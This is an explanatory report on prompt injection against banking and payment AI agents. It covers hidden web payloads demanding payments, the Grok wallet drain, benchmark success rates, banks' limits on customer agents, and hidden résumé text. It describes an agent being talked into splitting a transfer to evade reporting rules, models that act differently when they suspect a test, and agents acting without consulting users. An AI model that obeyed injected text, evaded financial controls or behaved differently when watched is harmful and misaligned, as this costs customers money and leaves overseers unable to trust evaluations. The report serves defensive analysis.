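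The second edition covered 34 models. TELUS Digital's *620,000 AI attacks* reports attack success rates from 1.3% to nearly 93%, with ten models below 5%. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time against models with ten billion parameters or fewer, which companies often choose to save money. The rate was 19.9% for models that reason before answering and 55.1% for the others. The choice of model therefore matters a good deal for direct attacks.

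These numbers don't transfer directly to a bank. TELUS Digital tested the models' built-in resistance, and it notes that guardrails and other measures can dramatically reduce the risk. But its assistants faced hostile messages only from the user. The benchmark didn't measure whether a model follows instructions in a record it has fetched for an innocent customer, which is the weakness Blue41 and Positive Security exploited.

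### A $5,000 instruction on a web page

In September 2026 PowerDMARC, an email security company, warned that hackers were hiding instructions in routine documents to hijack financial AI assistants. Its main example was text instructing an assistant with access to payments to send $5,000. PowerDMARC credited the discovery to another security company, Forcepoint, whose researcher Sewani had described the text in April in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*.

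Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, published what appears to be the earliest first-hand report, *Fooling AI Agents*, on 3 March. The team had found the text on two sites, including the one Forcepoint later reported. The text instructed any AI agent reading the page to open a PayPal link, send $5,000 and confirm, and was in a part of the page that browsers don't display. The PayPal account had the same name as one of the two sites.

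The text was on a web page, not in a bank's documents or a customer's inbox, so a bank's own assistant would be unlikely to come across it. It could work only on an agent that can both browse the web and make payments, such as a browser agent with a saved PayPal login.

Unit 42 rated the text "high" severity, but it bases its ratings on what the attacker wanted, because it can see few signs of whether an injection succeeds. Sewani called the text "weaponized", arguing that the exact amount, link and steps showed it was more than a probe. Those details are weak evidence, because anyone can type a precise sum into a web page, and another text on Sewani's list asks the AI for a poem about corn. PowerDMARC then presented the $5,000 text as an example of the danger to banks. None of the three names a victim or reports a payment.

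Other pages have tried to take smaller sums. Unit 42 found hidden instructions for agents to buy running shoes, make a donation or subscribe to a paid plan. Zscaler, another security company, also lists the site selling the shoes in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, as one of a group of sites it links to a single attacker. Adding the two companies' findings together would therefore count some attempts twice.

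Zscaler looked most closely at a fake software documentation page. Hidden text on the page told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence to clear an error. This request is cleverer than the $5,000 one because a small fee fits the agent's existing task. The page offered human visitors the same licence, so developers could fall for it too.

Zscaler tested the trick on an agent it built with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit. It ran the agent on 26 models, and four paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The test used no real money. A spending limit or a confirmation step might have stopped a live agent, but the limit would have to be very low to block a $3 purchase.

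Attempts like these seem to be uncommon on the open web. In Unit 42's data, the most common aim was to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6% of cases). Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found that many apparent injections were articles about prompt injection. SecurityWeek reports that the genuine ones were mostly pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search-engine manipulation and harmless guidance, with some malicious attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the researchers' conclusion that attackers had not yet used advanced methods "at scale".

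However, Google's scan relied on known patterns, and a politely worded injection like the one in Positive Security's invoice might not match any of them. The scan also left out social media. And no scan of public web pages can find text in a payment reference or an emailed invoice, where an attacker would put an injection to reach a bank's assistant.

### Whether anyone has lost money

Some summaries claim losses that the underlying reports don't show. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident database that is labelled as AI-generated, lists the Zscaler cases as attacks "resulting in financial losses". Zscaler recorded payments only in its own test. It found that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than this scam asked for, and suggested that the payments came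 from earlier attacks.

One theft by prompt injection took place outside banking in May 2026. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker took 3 billion DRB cryptocurrency tokens, then worth $150,000 to $200,000, from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, also lists the theft.

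According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker posted a message in Morse code, and Grok reportedly translated it into plain English in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, an automated trading bot. Bankrbot then carried out the reply as an order. The attacker had deleted the message, so CryptoSlate relied on other people's posts about it. Most of the money reportedly came back, according to CryptoSlate's *How one trader used morse code to trick Grok*.

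The theft depended on one program accepting another program's public post as permission to move money. A bank would be reckless to copy that design, and bank payment systems normally ask the customer to confirm. But Grok, like the banking assistant that Positive Security tested, decoded a disguised text and passed the result to software that acted on it.

No public report appears to document a bank customer who lost money because someone injected text into the bank's assistant. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a customer who fell for a message like Blue41's would give a criminal a working login, and the theft would look like ordinary phishing to the bank. To find the real cause, the bank would need a record of what its assistant displayed, and Leal writes that many chatbots lack the logs that regulators expect.

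## How often do attacks on financial agents succeed in tests?

Researchers rarely get to attack a live bank, so they test on simulated ones, where they can run thousands of attacks. Published success rates against AI agents range from 0.2% to 94%. Much of that variation comes from the choice of model, and most of the rest from how many attempts the attacker gets and what the researchers count as a success.

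### A simulated bank account

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the test environment that many later studies use. It simulates an office, a team chat, a travel agency and a bank account, each with an agent that can act in it.

The banking part, or suite, gives the agent 11 tools for jobs such as making payments and summarising statements. It has 16 user tasks, which are ordinary requests such as paying a bill saved as a file. It also has 9 injection tasks, which are goals for an attacker, such as sending as much of the customer's money as possible to the attacker's account. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task, which gives 144 cases. Each case runs like this:

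1. The agent receives the customer's request and starts calling tools.
2. One of the tools returns a record that contains the attacker's text. The researchers put the text only where an outsider could have written it and where the agent has to look to do its job.
3. The agent carries on until it finishes.
4. Ordinary code compares the account before and after, and records whether the agent completed the customer's task, the attacker's goal or both.

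Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report three measures:

- Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing harmful.
- The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

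An agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without the agent's utility, the share of users' tasks it completes. An injection that fails to move any money can still stop the agent from paying the user's bill. In the 2024 tests, most models' utility fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack.

Models were much weaker then. All of them solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks on the best agents succeeded in under 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried. To check for this, AgentDojo gives the agent each injection task as an ordinary request and sees whether it can do the task at all, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

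Small changes in wording greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. The researchers' most effective attack posed as a message from the account holder. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded 46% of the time when it named nobody, but only 23% of the time when it got the customer's name wrong. An attacker who sends a bank transfer rarely has to guess the name, though, because banks usually ask for the recipient's name.

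### Which data leaks

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) adds injection tasks to the banking suite in which the attacker tries to get the agent to email out personal data it saw while working for the customer. On the 16 user tasks, attacks succeeded about 20% of the time on average and 40% of the time against Llama 4. The six models tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4, are now old, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

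The success rate depended heavily on which data the attacker asked for. Injections that asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the customer's balance and address succeeded in 93% of cases, while those that asked for the password alone never did. Llama 4 was the only model that leaked the password when asked for it alone. When the injection asked for the password and one other detail, most models disclosed the other detail and withheld the password, but GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the password in 3 of 16 cases and Llama 4 in 2. Most of the models could be made to leak the password when the injection also asked for two other details.

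Alizadeh and colleagues think that safety training probably makes models less likely to act on requests containing the word "password". This is of limited help to a bank, because a well-built assistant can't read customers' passwords anyway. It often has to read balances and addresses, though, and a fraudster who knows both can pose convincingly as the bank.

The count may also overstate how often attacks succeed. In the paper's sample replies, the agent tells the account holder her own balance, so the attacker learned nothing unless the agent also sent the email.

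The researchers then added 32 tasks generated with language models and tested GPT-4o on all 48. On average, attacks succeeded about 15% of the time. The earlier 20% was an average over six models, so the lower figure doesn't show an improvement. On the original tasks, attacks on GPT-4o alone had succeeded about 17% of the time when the attacker used the right names.

Attacks succeeded most often when customers asked about account information, login details or security alerts, and less often when they asked for transfers or payments. This is probably because an injected request to look up data and pass it on resembles the task the customer has just given the agent.

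The paper's results put questions about transactions among the safer tasks, but its conclusion gives "transactional queries" as an example of the vulnerable ones. This inconsistency matters because a question about recent transactions triggered the attack on Blue41's client.

### Requests that break a bank's own rules

AgentDojo's banking agent works for a customer, while *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that do the work of a financial firm's staff, such as approving loans and checking international payments. Its 31 simulated workflows are based on real regulatory cases, and each workflow has a database that the agent can change. The workflows contain 107 vulnerabilities, which are specific ways to get the agent to break a rule. Of these, 35% involve breaches of regulations, 28% fraudulent approvals and 12% leaks of information.

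The researchers tried eight techniques on each vulnerability, 856 attacks in all. They classify two as prompt injection, in which a message forges a system notice or the settings of a tool. Four come from jailbreaking, such as giving the agent a role to play. The other two, posing as someone in authority and claiming an emergency, resemble the tricks fraudsters use on human staff. All the attacks come from the person making the request, so FinVault measures direct injection and doesn't show what happens when an agent reads a record with planted instructions.

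Yang and colleagues ran ten models that were available in January 2026. The table gives six of them.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Vulnerabilities that fell to at least one technique |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

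The share of vulnerabilities matters more to a bank, since an attacker needs only one technique that works. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this measure because its failures covered more of the vulnerabilities, even though it resisted slightly more attacks.

Persuading the agent generally worked better than disguising the request. Against Qwen3-Max, role playing succeeded 64.5% of the time and encoded text 41.1%. In one case, the attacker posed as the IT department running a test, and the agent agreed to split a transfer of 1,000,000 into ten parts to avoid the reporting rules for large payments. In another, the attacker posed as a colleague and asked for final approval of a 1.5 million yuan loan to someone who earned 15,000 yuan a month. The agent refused because its policy capped loans at 15 times monthly income. That rule was easy to apply, whereas in the first case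 the agent had to judge whether the test was genuine.

Some of these failures depend on tools that a careful bank wouldn't build. For example, FinVault's remittance tool accepts a setting that overrides the sanctions check, so the bank relies on the model to respect the result. The attack success rates therefore show how far a bank can trust a model's judgement when nothing else enforces the rule, and they would probably be lower with stricter tools.

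Averaged over the ten models, attacks succeeded most often in insurance, at about 34%. But insurance was the weakest area for only three models, including Qwen3-Max, where 65.2% of insurance attacks succeeded. Yang and colleagues suggest that insurance work leaves more room for discretion than lending does. That is plausible, but their list of workflows puts insurance claim review under credit and supply-chain credit review under insurance. If the results use the same grouping, they don't support this explanation.

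### The newest models

The best of the newer models resist injection much better. A benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company, contains 1,130 indirect injection attacks in 28 scenarios that involve coding, using tools and operating a screen. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), these attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate within 15 attempts was 20.0%.

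In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own tests, so buyers no longer have to rely only on model makers' figures. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on prompt injection, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attempts. Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%, even though Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

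Nemotron is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Open-weight models generally did worse in the tracker than closed ones. A bank that wants to keep customers' data on its own servers will often need an open-weight model and may have to accept much weaker resistance to injection.

Safeguards around a model can lower the rate further. When Opus 5 operated a browser without them, attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time. When Anthropic added safeguards that check what the model reads for injections and review risky actions before they happen, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be around 2%.

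Safeguards don't always help much. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When it operated a screen without them, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. An agent that clicks through a bank's website for a customer works more like the screen test, so a vendor's coding results don't show that the agent is safe.

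Progress has also been uneven. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. An outside review, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, concluded that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic had reported this quietly under a reassuring headline. Both can be right, because the model did better on some of Anthropic's tests than on others. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next version, reports an improvement against indirect injection. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as "significantly more robust" to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

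### Why a low rate still matters

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and measured success rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the success rate against a model from November 2025 rose from 4.7% on one attempt to 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The table compares several measured rates with the formula's predictions.

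| Test | One attempt | Measured after more attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The gap arises because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose that attacks always succeed in 5 out of 100 scenarios and never in the other 95. The success rate is then 5% with one attempt per scenario or with 100. Real models are somewhere between this extreme and full independence of attempts.

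This is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker who finds a scenario that always works can keep using it.

The number of attempts also depends on how the attacker reaches the model. A customer in a chat window can try again within seconds and see what went wrong. Someone who plants text in payment references gets one attempt for each customer who asks about them and normally can't see the reply, but can reach many customers at once.

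This example uses illustrative numbers that nobody has measured at a real bank. An attacker sends 100,000 transfers of one cent each, which costs €1,000 before fees. If 5% of the recipients ask the bank's assistant a question that brings up the transfer, the attacker's text enters the assistant's context 5,000 times. If 1% of those attacks work, 50 customers see the attacker's message. At 0.2%, the one-attempt success rate for Opus 5, ten customers would see it.

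Those customers would still have to act on the message. The attacker would also need 100,000 account numbers, and a bank should notice that many tiny transfers with similar references. But the 1% is based on the assumption that the attacker sends the text without testing it. An attacker with an account at the same bank could first try different wordings there for a cent each. The campaign would reach many more than 50 of those 5,000 customers if one wording worked reliably, but it might reach nobody if none did.

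### What fixed test attacks leave out

Most of these tests use a fixed set of attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues warned against this in 2024, because it is easy to build a defence that stops a particular attack but fails against a slightly different one. They designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add new attacks. Even choosing the best of four wordings for each case raised the success rate by about 10 points, and attackers who adapt to a defence can do much better.

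Attack success also depends on where the injected text appears. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo, placing identical text in either a tool's output or its description. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% through the output and 6.8% through the description.

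When Sakib and colleagues compared the models in pairs, moving the injected text from tool outputs to tool descriptions reversed the order of 55% of the pairs in the banking suite. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so a bank's ranking of models on one entry point was no use for predicting their ranking on the other. Testing only the tool outputs understated the higher of a model's two attack success rates by 9.1 percentage points on average, but the median was 1.4 points because two models accounted for most of the difference. This problem matters less for a bank that writes all its own tool descriptions than for one that connects its agent to other companies' tools.

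Single-message tests can also understate how often attacks succeed in a conversation. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests on 15 models without added guardrails. Against GPT-5.4, 2.7% of single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 24.7% of attacks that continued over several turns. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 3.6% to 16.2%. For Amazon's Nova Micro, it fell from 64.9% to 30.9%, so the single-message results didn't predict the multi-turn results well. Some of the content tested, such as hate speech, has little to do with bank records. The finding matters mainly for customer chat, where an attacker can rephrase a request after each refusal.

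Fixed tests can also exaggerate the danger. AgentDojo sets no realistic limits on the length or format of the injected text, whereas a payment reference has to be short. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told reporters that attackers increasingly use long passages that look like code, which models treat as genuine instructions. Such passages would fit in an invoice or a contract but not in a single payment reference.

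Some harms don't appear in the success rates. AgentDojo checks the state of the account, so it would probably miss a message like Blue41's, which deceives the customer without changing the account. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their rate counts every successful attack equally, so a leaked balance would count as much as an illegal payment abroad. Zeng and colleagues point out that researchers still validate many defences on simplified benchmarks rather than under the conditions of a working financial firm.

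The newest models are also harder to test because they increasingly recognise tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI found something similar in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the company's safety report. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its measured attack success rate will be too low. Nobody appears to have measured how much this affects injection results, but a bank could reduce the problem by testing with realistic records in its own application.

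## Why are banks restricting their customers' own AI agents?

A bank chooses the model, tools and records for the assistants described so far, but a customer's own agent comes from another company. The Paypers' *Plaid launches Agent Detection for AI agents* lists four that came out within weeks of each other in 2026: Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots, Anthropic's Claude Duet and Grok Bot. All four can log in to a bank through a web browser.

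### An attack the bank can't see

Suppose a customer asks her agent to pay this month's bills. The agent opens an emailed invoice that contains an attacker's hidden instruction, then logs in to her bank and pays the attacker. The injection was in her email, which the bank never sees, so a filter on the bank's own assistant can't catch it. The bank receives the right password and an ordinary payment order.

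The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that logs in as the customer has all her permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail. It adds that logging in this way defeats multi-factor authentication "by design". That goes too far, because if the bank asks the customer to approve each new payee on her phone, the agent gets past that step only if she approves without looking or has given it access to her codes.

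The bank can't choose the agent's model either, so it has no way to make its customers pick one that resists injection well.

### Shared passwords and data-sharing services

One of the two ways an agent can get into a customer's account is with her username and password. It can then do whatever she can do online, which may include adding payees and moving money. Most banks' terms forbid customers from sharing their login details.

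The other way is through a data-sharing service such as Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts. The customer authorises the connection, and the agent receives balances and transactions through an interface the bank has approved. The agent never gets the password and can't make payments. However, Mother Jones reports that some users give Plaid itself their login details, while others approve the connection through their bank's own portal. On that portal, Chase customers choose whether their consent lasts six months, a year or "always", according to Empower's *Chase Consent Duration Changes*. A customer who picks "always" to get one question answered may forget that the agent can still read her account years later.

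Read-only access stops an injected agent from sending money out of the account, but it doesn't protect the data. An agent that reads bank records, opens web pages and sends messages meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. Payment references also pass through the connection, so a two-cent transfer like the one Blue41 sent could carry an injection into the customer's own agent. The bank's limits on links and images wouldn't apply, because the reply appears in another company's app. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this attack publicly.

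An agent may also have a saved card, which it can use at a shop without going through the bank's website. Amazon blocked Muse in September because the agent appeared to capture and store customers' login details, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026).

### What banks reported in October 2026

JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on 13 October that the bank would not let in every outside agent. Charles Schwab and Citigroup described similar policies within days. Banks were therefore already restricting agents by 22 October, when Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by Axios, that major US banks were finding unapproved agents inside customer accounts.

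Customers had generally given these agents permission and a password, which broke the bank's rules. Some agents had also contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Mills relied on unnamed sources. One bank executive told her that banks struggle to distinguish an authorised agent from one that has gone rogue.

Mills later played down the more alarming reading, telling CBS News that the agents weren't hacking or draining accounts and were largely doing what their users had asked (*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*). Her example of unapproved behaviour was an agent that called a bank with a complaint without consulting the account holder. A banking source told Reuters that activity can't count as unauthorised if the customer shared the password (Nair, Basil and colleagues, *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer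 accounts*).

None of these reports attributes an agent's behaviour to prompt injection. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* says there are no confirmed reports of customers losing money. An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. Jake Williams, a security analyst, told Scripps News that a rogue agent is one that carries out its task in a way nobody anticipated. But an injected agent would look much the same to the bank, so injection can't be ruled out from these reports.

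Nobody knows how common the agents are. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said his firm blocks attempts in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. He told Reuters this was not many, but his figure covers only the agents Schwab recognised. Morgan Stanley's statement that it has seen no rogue agents likewise leaves out any it failed to recognise.

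The table shows how six firms responded by the end of November.

| Firm | Agent logs in with the customer's password | Agent reads data through an approved service | Who answers for the agent under the firm's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks it | Allows it | The customer |
| Bank of America | Restricts it and tells customers never to share passwords | Allows it | The customer, if she shared her password |
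| Citigroup | Forbids it | Allows it in limited form | The customer, even if the agent exceeds its instructions |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks it | Not reported | Not reported |
| Wells Fargo | Permits it at the customer's risk, but may block particular tools | Allows it | The customer |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks it | Allows it, and is building its own read-only connection | Not reported |

JPMorgan's new terms start on 1 January 2027 according to the National Law Review, but on 27 October 2026 according to More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*. Some smaller banks are instead giving agents access to accounts, as Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*.

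### The case for blocking

Dimon argues that outside agents are "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" and warned that there could be thousands of rogue ones. Speakers in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* say these agents are hard to handle because banks built their fraud and identity checks for people, and an agent uses a real customer's credentials. In *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026), Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, which sets authentication standards, says banks are right to limit or block agents that have no verifiable credentials.

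Banks also have a financial reason to restrict agents. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could move savings out of checking accounts that pay roughly 0.1% into alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. The National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. Meanwhile, JPMorgan is piloting Smart Cash, its own tool for moving customers' money to earn more, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026).

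The banks' financial interest in deposits doesn't make the security argument wrong, since an agent hijacked by prompt injection could do real damage with a customer's password. Whether banks let agents make payments once they can identify them will be a better test of their reasons. JPMorgan has given no timeline for allowing such payments.

### The case for read-only access

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argued that banks should support agents that customers have authorised. He called the activity Axios described "in no way cyberattacks". He said banks that want limits could give agents read-only access, and that full access with a customer's password is in "a different risk category".

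Banks already give budgeting apps such as Quicken limited access. Schwab's planned connection would let outside agents check balances and do research but not move money. Schwab has to enforce that limit itself because the standard it is using, the Model Context Protocol, doesn't make a connection read-only. AI companies are also offering limited access. Plaid gave the Instinct assistant a read-only connection in November, according to PYMNTS's *Plaid Powers Instinct AI Assistant’s Ability to Have Personalized Financial Conversations* (2026).

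Read-only access would satisfy most customers for now. PYMNTS's *Plaid Teams With Google for AI-Powered Personal Finance* (2026) cites surveys in which only 16% of respondents were interested in letting AI manage their money directly, down from 20% in late 2025. Even among the heaviest AI users, only 41% were interested.

### The case for open access

When Plaid settled a dispute with JPMorgan in September 2025 by agreeing to pay for access to customer data, it argued that consumers should have the right "to access and share their own financial data". Martin Kleinbard, a former official at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), objected to two powerful companies setting such terms between themselves. In American Banker's *JPMorganChase reaches deal to charge Plaid for customer data*, he called for a new federal rule under which whichever party adds value to the data would be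 paid.

In 2024, the CFPB wrote a rule requiring banks to share customers' data, free of charge, with third parties those customers authorise. Bank trade groups sued, and a court blocked enforcement. The CFPB is now rewriting the rule, including the ban on fees.

A right to share data doesn't settle whether an agent may pay bills. For customers, the argument for letting agents make payments is mostly convenience. TechRadar's *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* notes that an agent can buy something the moment its price drops. An agent can also move idle savings to an account that pays more interest, which would benefit the customer at their current bank's expense. Plaid wants an approved route on which customers consent to specific actions, rather than unlimited access.

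Robinhood, a US brokerage, already offers something in between. Its accounts for agents hold separate funds and have limits and a switch that stops the agent, but the customer bears the risk. An injection could still cost the customer money, but only the money in that account.

### Who pays if an injected agent pays the wrong person?

The new terms of several US banks would treat the customer whose agent paid a false invoice as having authorised that payment. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says that the bank may treat an AI tool's requests as if they came directly from the customer. According to More, Citigroup's terms extend this to actions beyond the agent's authority, and the bank need not investigate whether the agent ignored its instructions.

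These clauses extend rules that banks already apply to human delegates. The previous version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers responsible for a delegate's transactions, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited it. A customer can pursue a human delegate who steals from her, but she can't pursue the AI agent itself.

Contract terms can't override federal law. Regulation E, the US rule on consumers' electronic transfers, makes the bank bear most of the loss from an unauthorised transfer if the customer reports it promptly. But it doesn't protect a customer against transfers by someone she gave her password to, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Under the official commentary, this exclusion applies even when the person exceeds the authority she gave.

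If an agent counts as such a person, the customer bears the loss from the injected payment. Her lawyer could argue that software isn't a person, because the rule defines a person as a human being or an organisation. The lawyer could also argue that the attacker, whom she never authorised, made the payment. Neither argument is certain to succeed. *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026) reports that financial services lawyers expect court cases over agents to test the limits of consumer protection law.

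In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive requires a bank to refund a payment the customer didn't consent to. She usually bears at most €50 unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. For most online payments, she must also approve the specific amount and payee with a second factor, which gives her a chance to notice the attacker's name on her phone. If she approves the payment anyway, the bank can argue that she consented. If she let the agent approve payments for her, the bank can allege gross negligence.

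EU law also lets licensed companies start payments from a customer's account with her consent. If an agent used such a company, the bank would refund an unauthorised payment and could then recover the money from the company if it was at fault. If the agent instead logs in with the customer's password, there is no such company for the bank to recover the money from.

Britain also has a reimbursement scheme for people whom fraudsters trick into making a payment themselves. Banks must refund up to £85,000 per claim, with the sender's and recipient's banks splitting the cost, according to *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it*, an article by the security vendor Callsign. It isn't clear that the scheme would cover an injection, because the attacker deceives the agent and the customer may know nothing about it.

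The agent's developer could do the most to prevent the loss, because it chooses the model and can require confirmation before each payment. Under the new bank terms, customers have to try to recover the loss from the developer themselves. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers. Those rules might make developers liable for part of such losses.

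### Identifying an agent to a bank

In November 2026 Plaid launched Agent Detection, which uses thousands of signals to estimate whether a person or an agent is behind a session, and which company's agent it is. Plaid reports that it found 2.3 times as many agent sessions as competing products did without raising more false alarms, but this comparison doesn't show how many agents it missed.

Meta is developing a different approach, a protocol called Poppy that would let an agent announce that it is acting for a customer. The announcement would help banks recognize honest agents, but a criminal's bot could omit it, or pretend to be Muse if the bank can't verify the message.

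The FIDO Alliance is working with other standards bodies on digital credentials that would make such a check possible. Shikiar describes an agent that can show signed proof of who authorised it, what it may do and within what limits. This depends on people having digital identities to sign with. Sweden and Norway already have them for banking, and EU countries are supposed to offer their citizens an identity wallet by the end of 2026. In the United States, only some states issue them.

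Identifying the agent wouldn't stop an injection on its own, because an injected agent is still the customer's real agent and has her valid permission. Protection depends on how narrow that permission is. If she has authorised payments only to her electricity company, up to €200, the bank can refuse an attacker's invoice without knowing about the injection. But if she has told the agent to "pay my bills", the bank has no reason to refuse.

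## How many job applicants hide text in their résumés for AI screeners?

About one résumé in a hundred contains text hidden for AI screeners, according to the best count so far, in which Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a company that sells recruiting software. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for the payment references and invoices that banking assistants read, so résumés are the clearest evidence of how often people try prompt injection in practice.

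A hireEZ product that matches applicants to jobs supplied 83,277 of the résumés, from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several employers' applicant tracking systems and go back to July 2019. hireEZ removed names and contact details before the analysis. The company has an interest in the results because it now uses the study's detectors in its products. One author works at hireEZ, and another was its chief AI scientist while it collected the data, according to *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University press release.

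### How applicants hide text

Zhang and colleagues list four ways to put text in a PDF that software will extract but a recruiter won't see:

- Colour: the text matches the background, such as white on white.
- Size: the text is one point high or smaller, so it looks like a speck or a thin line.
- Position: the text lies outside the visible page or behind another object.
- Layers: the text is in a part of the file that extraction software reads but a PDF viewer doesn't display.

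Anyone with an ordinary PDF editor can hide text in a résumé. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a more elaborate method that uses a font that draws the wrong shape for each character, so the text on the page differs from the text that software extracts. One applicant hid more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a headshot photo, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report.

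### How the two detectors work

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors. The rule-based detector first runs four checks on every piece of text in the PDF. It looks for type smaller than about 4 points and for a text colour almost identical to the background. It then renders the area as an image and checks whether the brightness barely varies and whether ink covers less than 1.5% of the area. Résumés with nothing suspicious pass. About 2% fail a check, and the language model GPT-5 then reads the suspicious excerpts and decides whether each is an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident.

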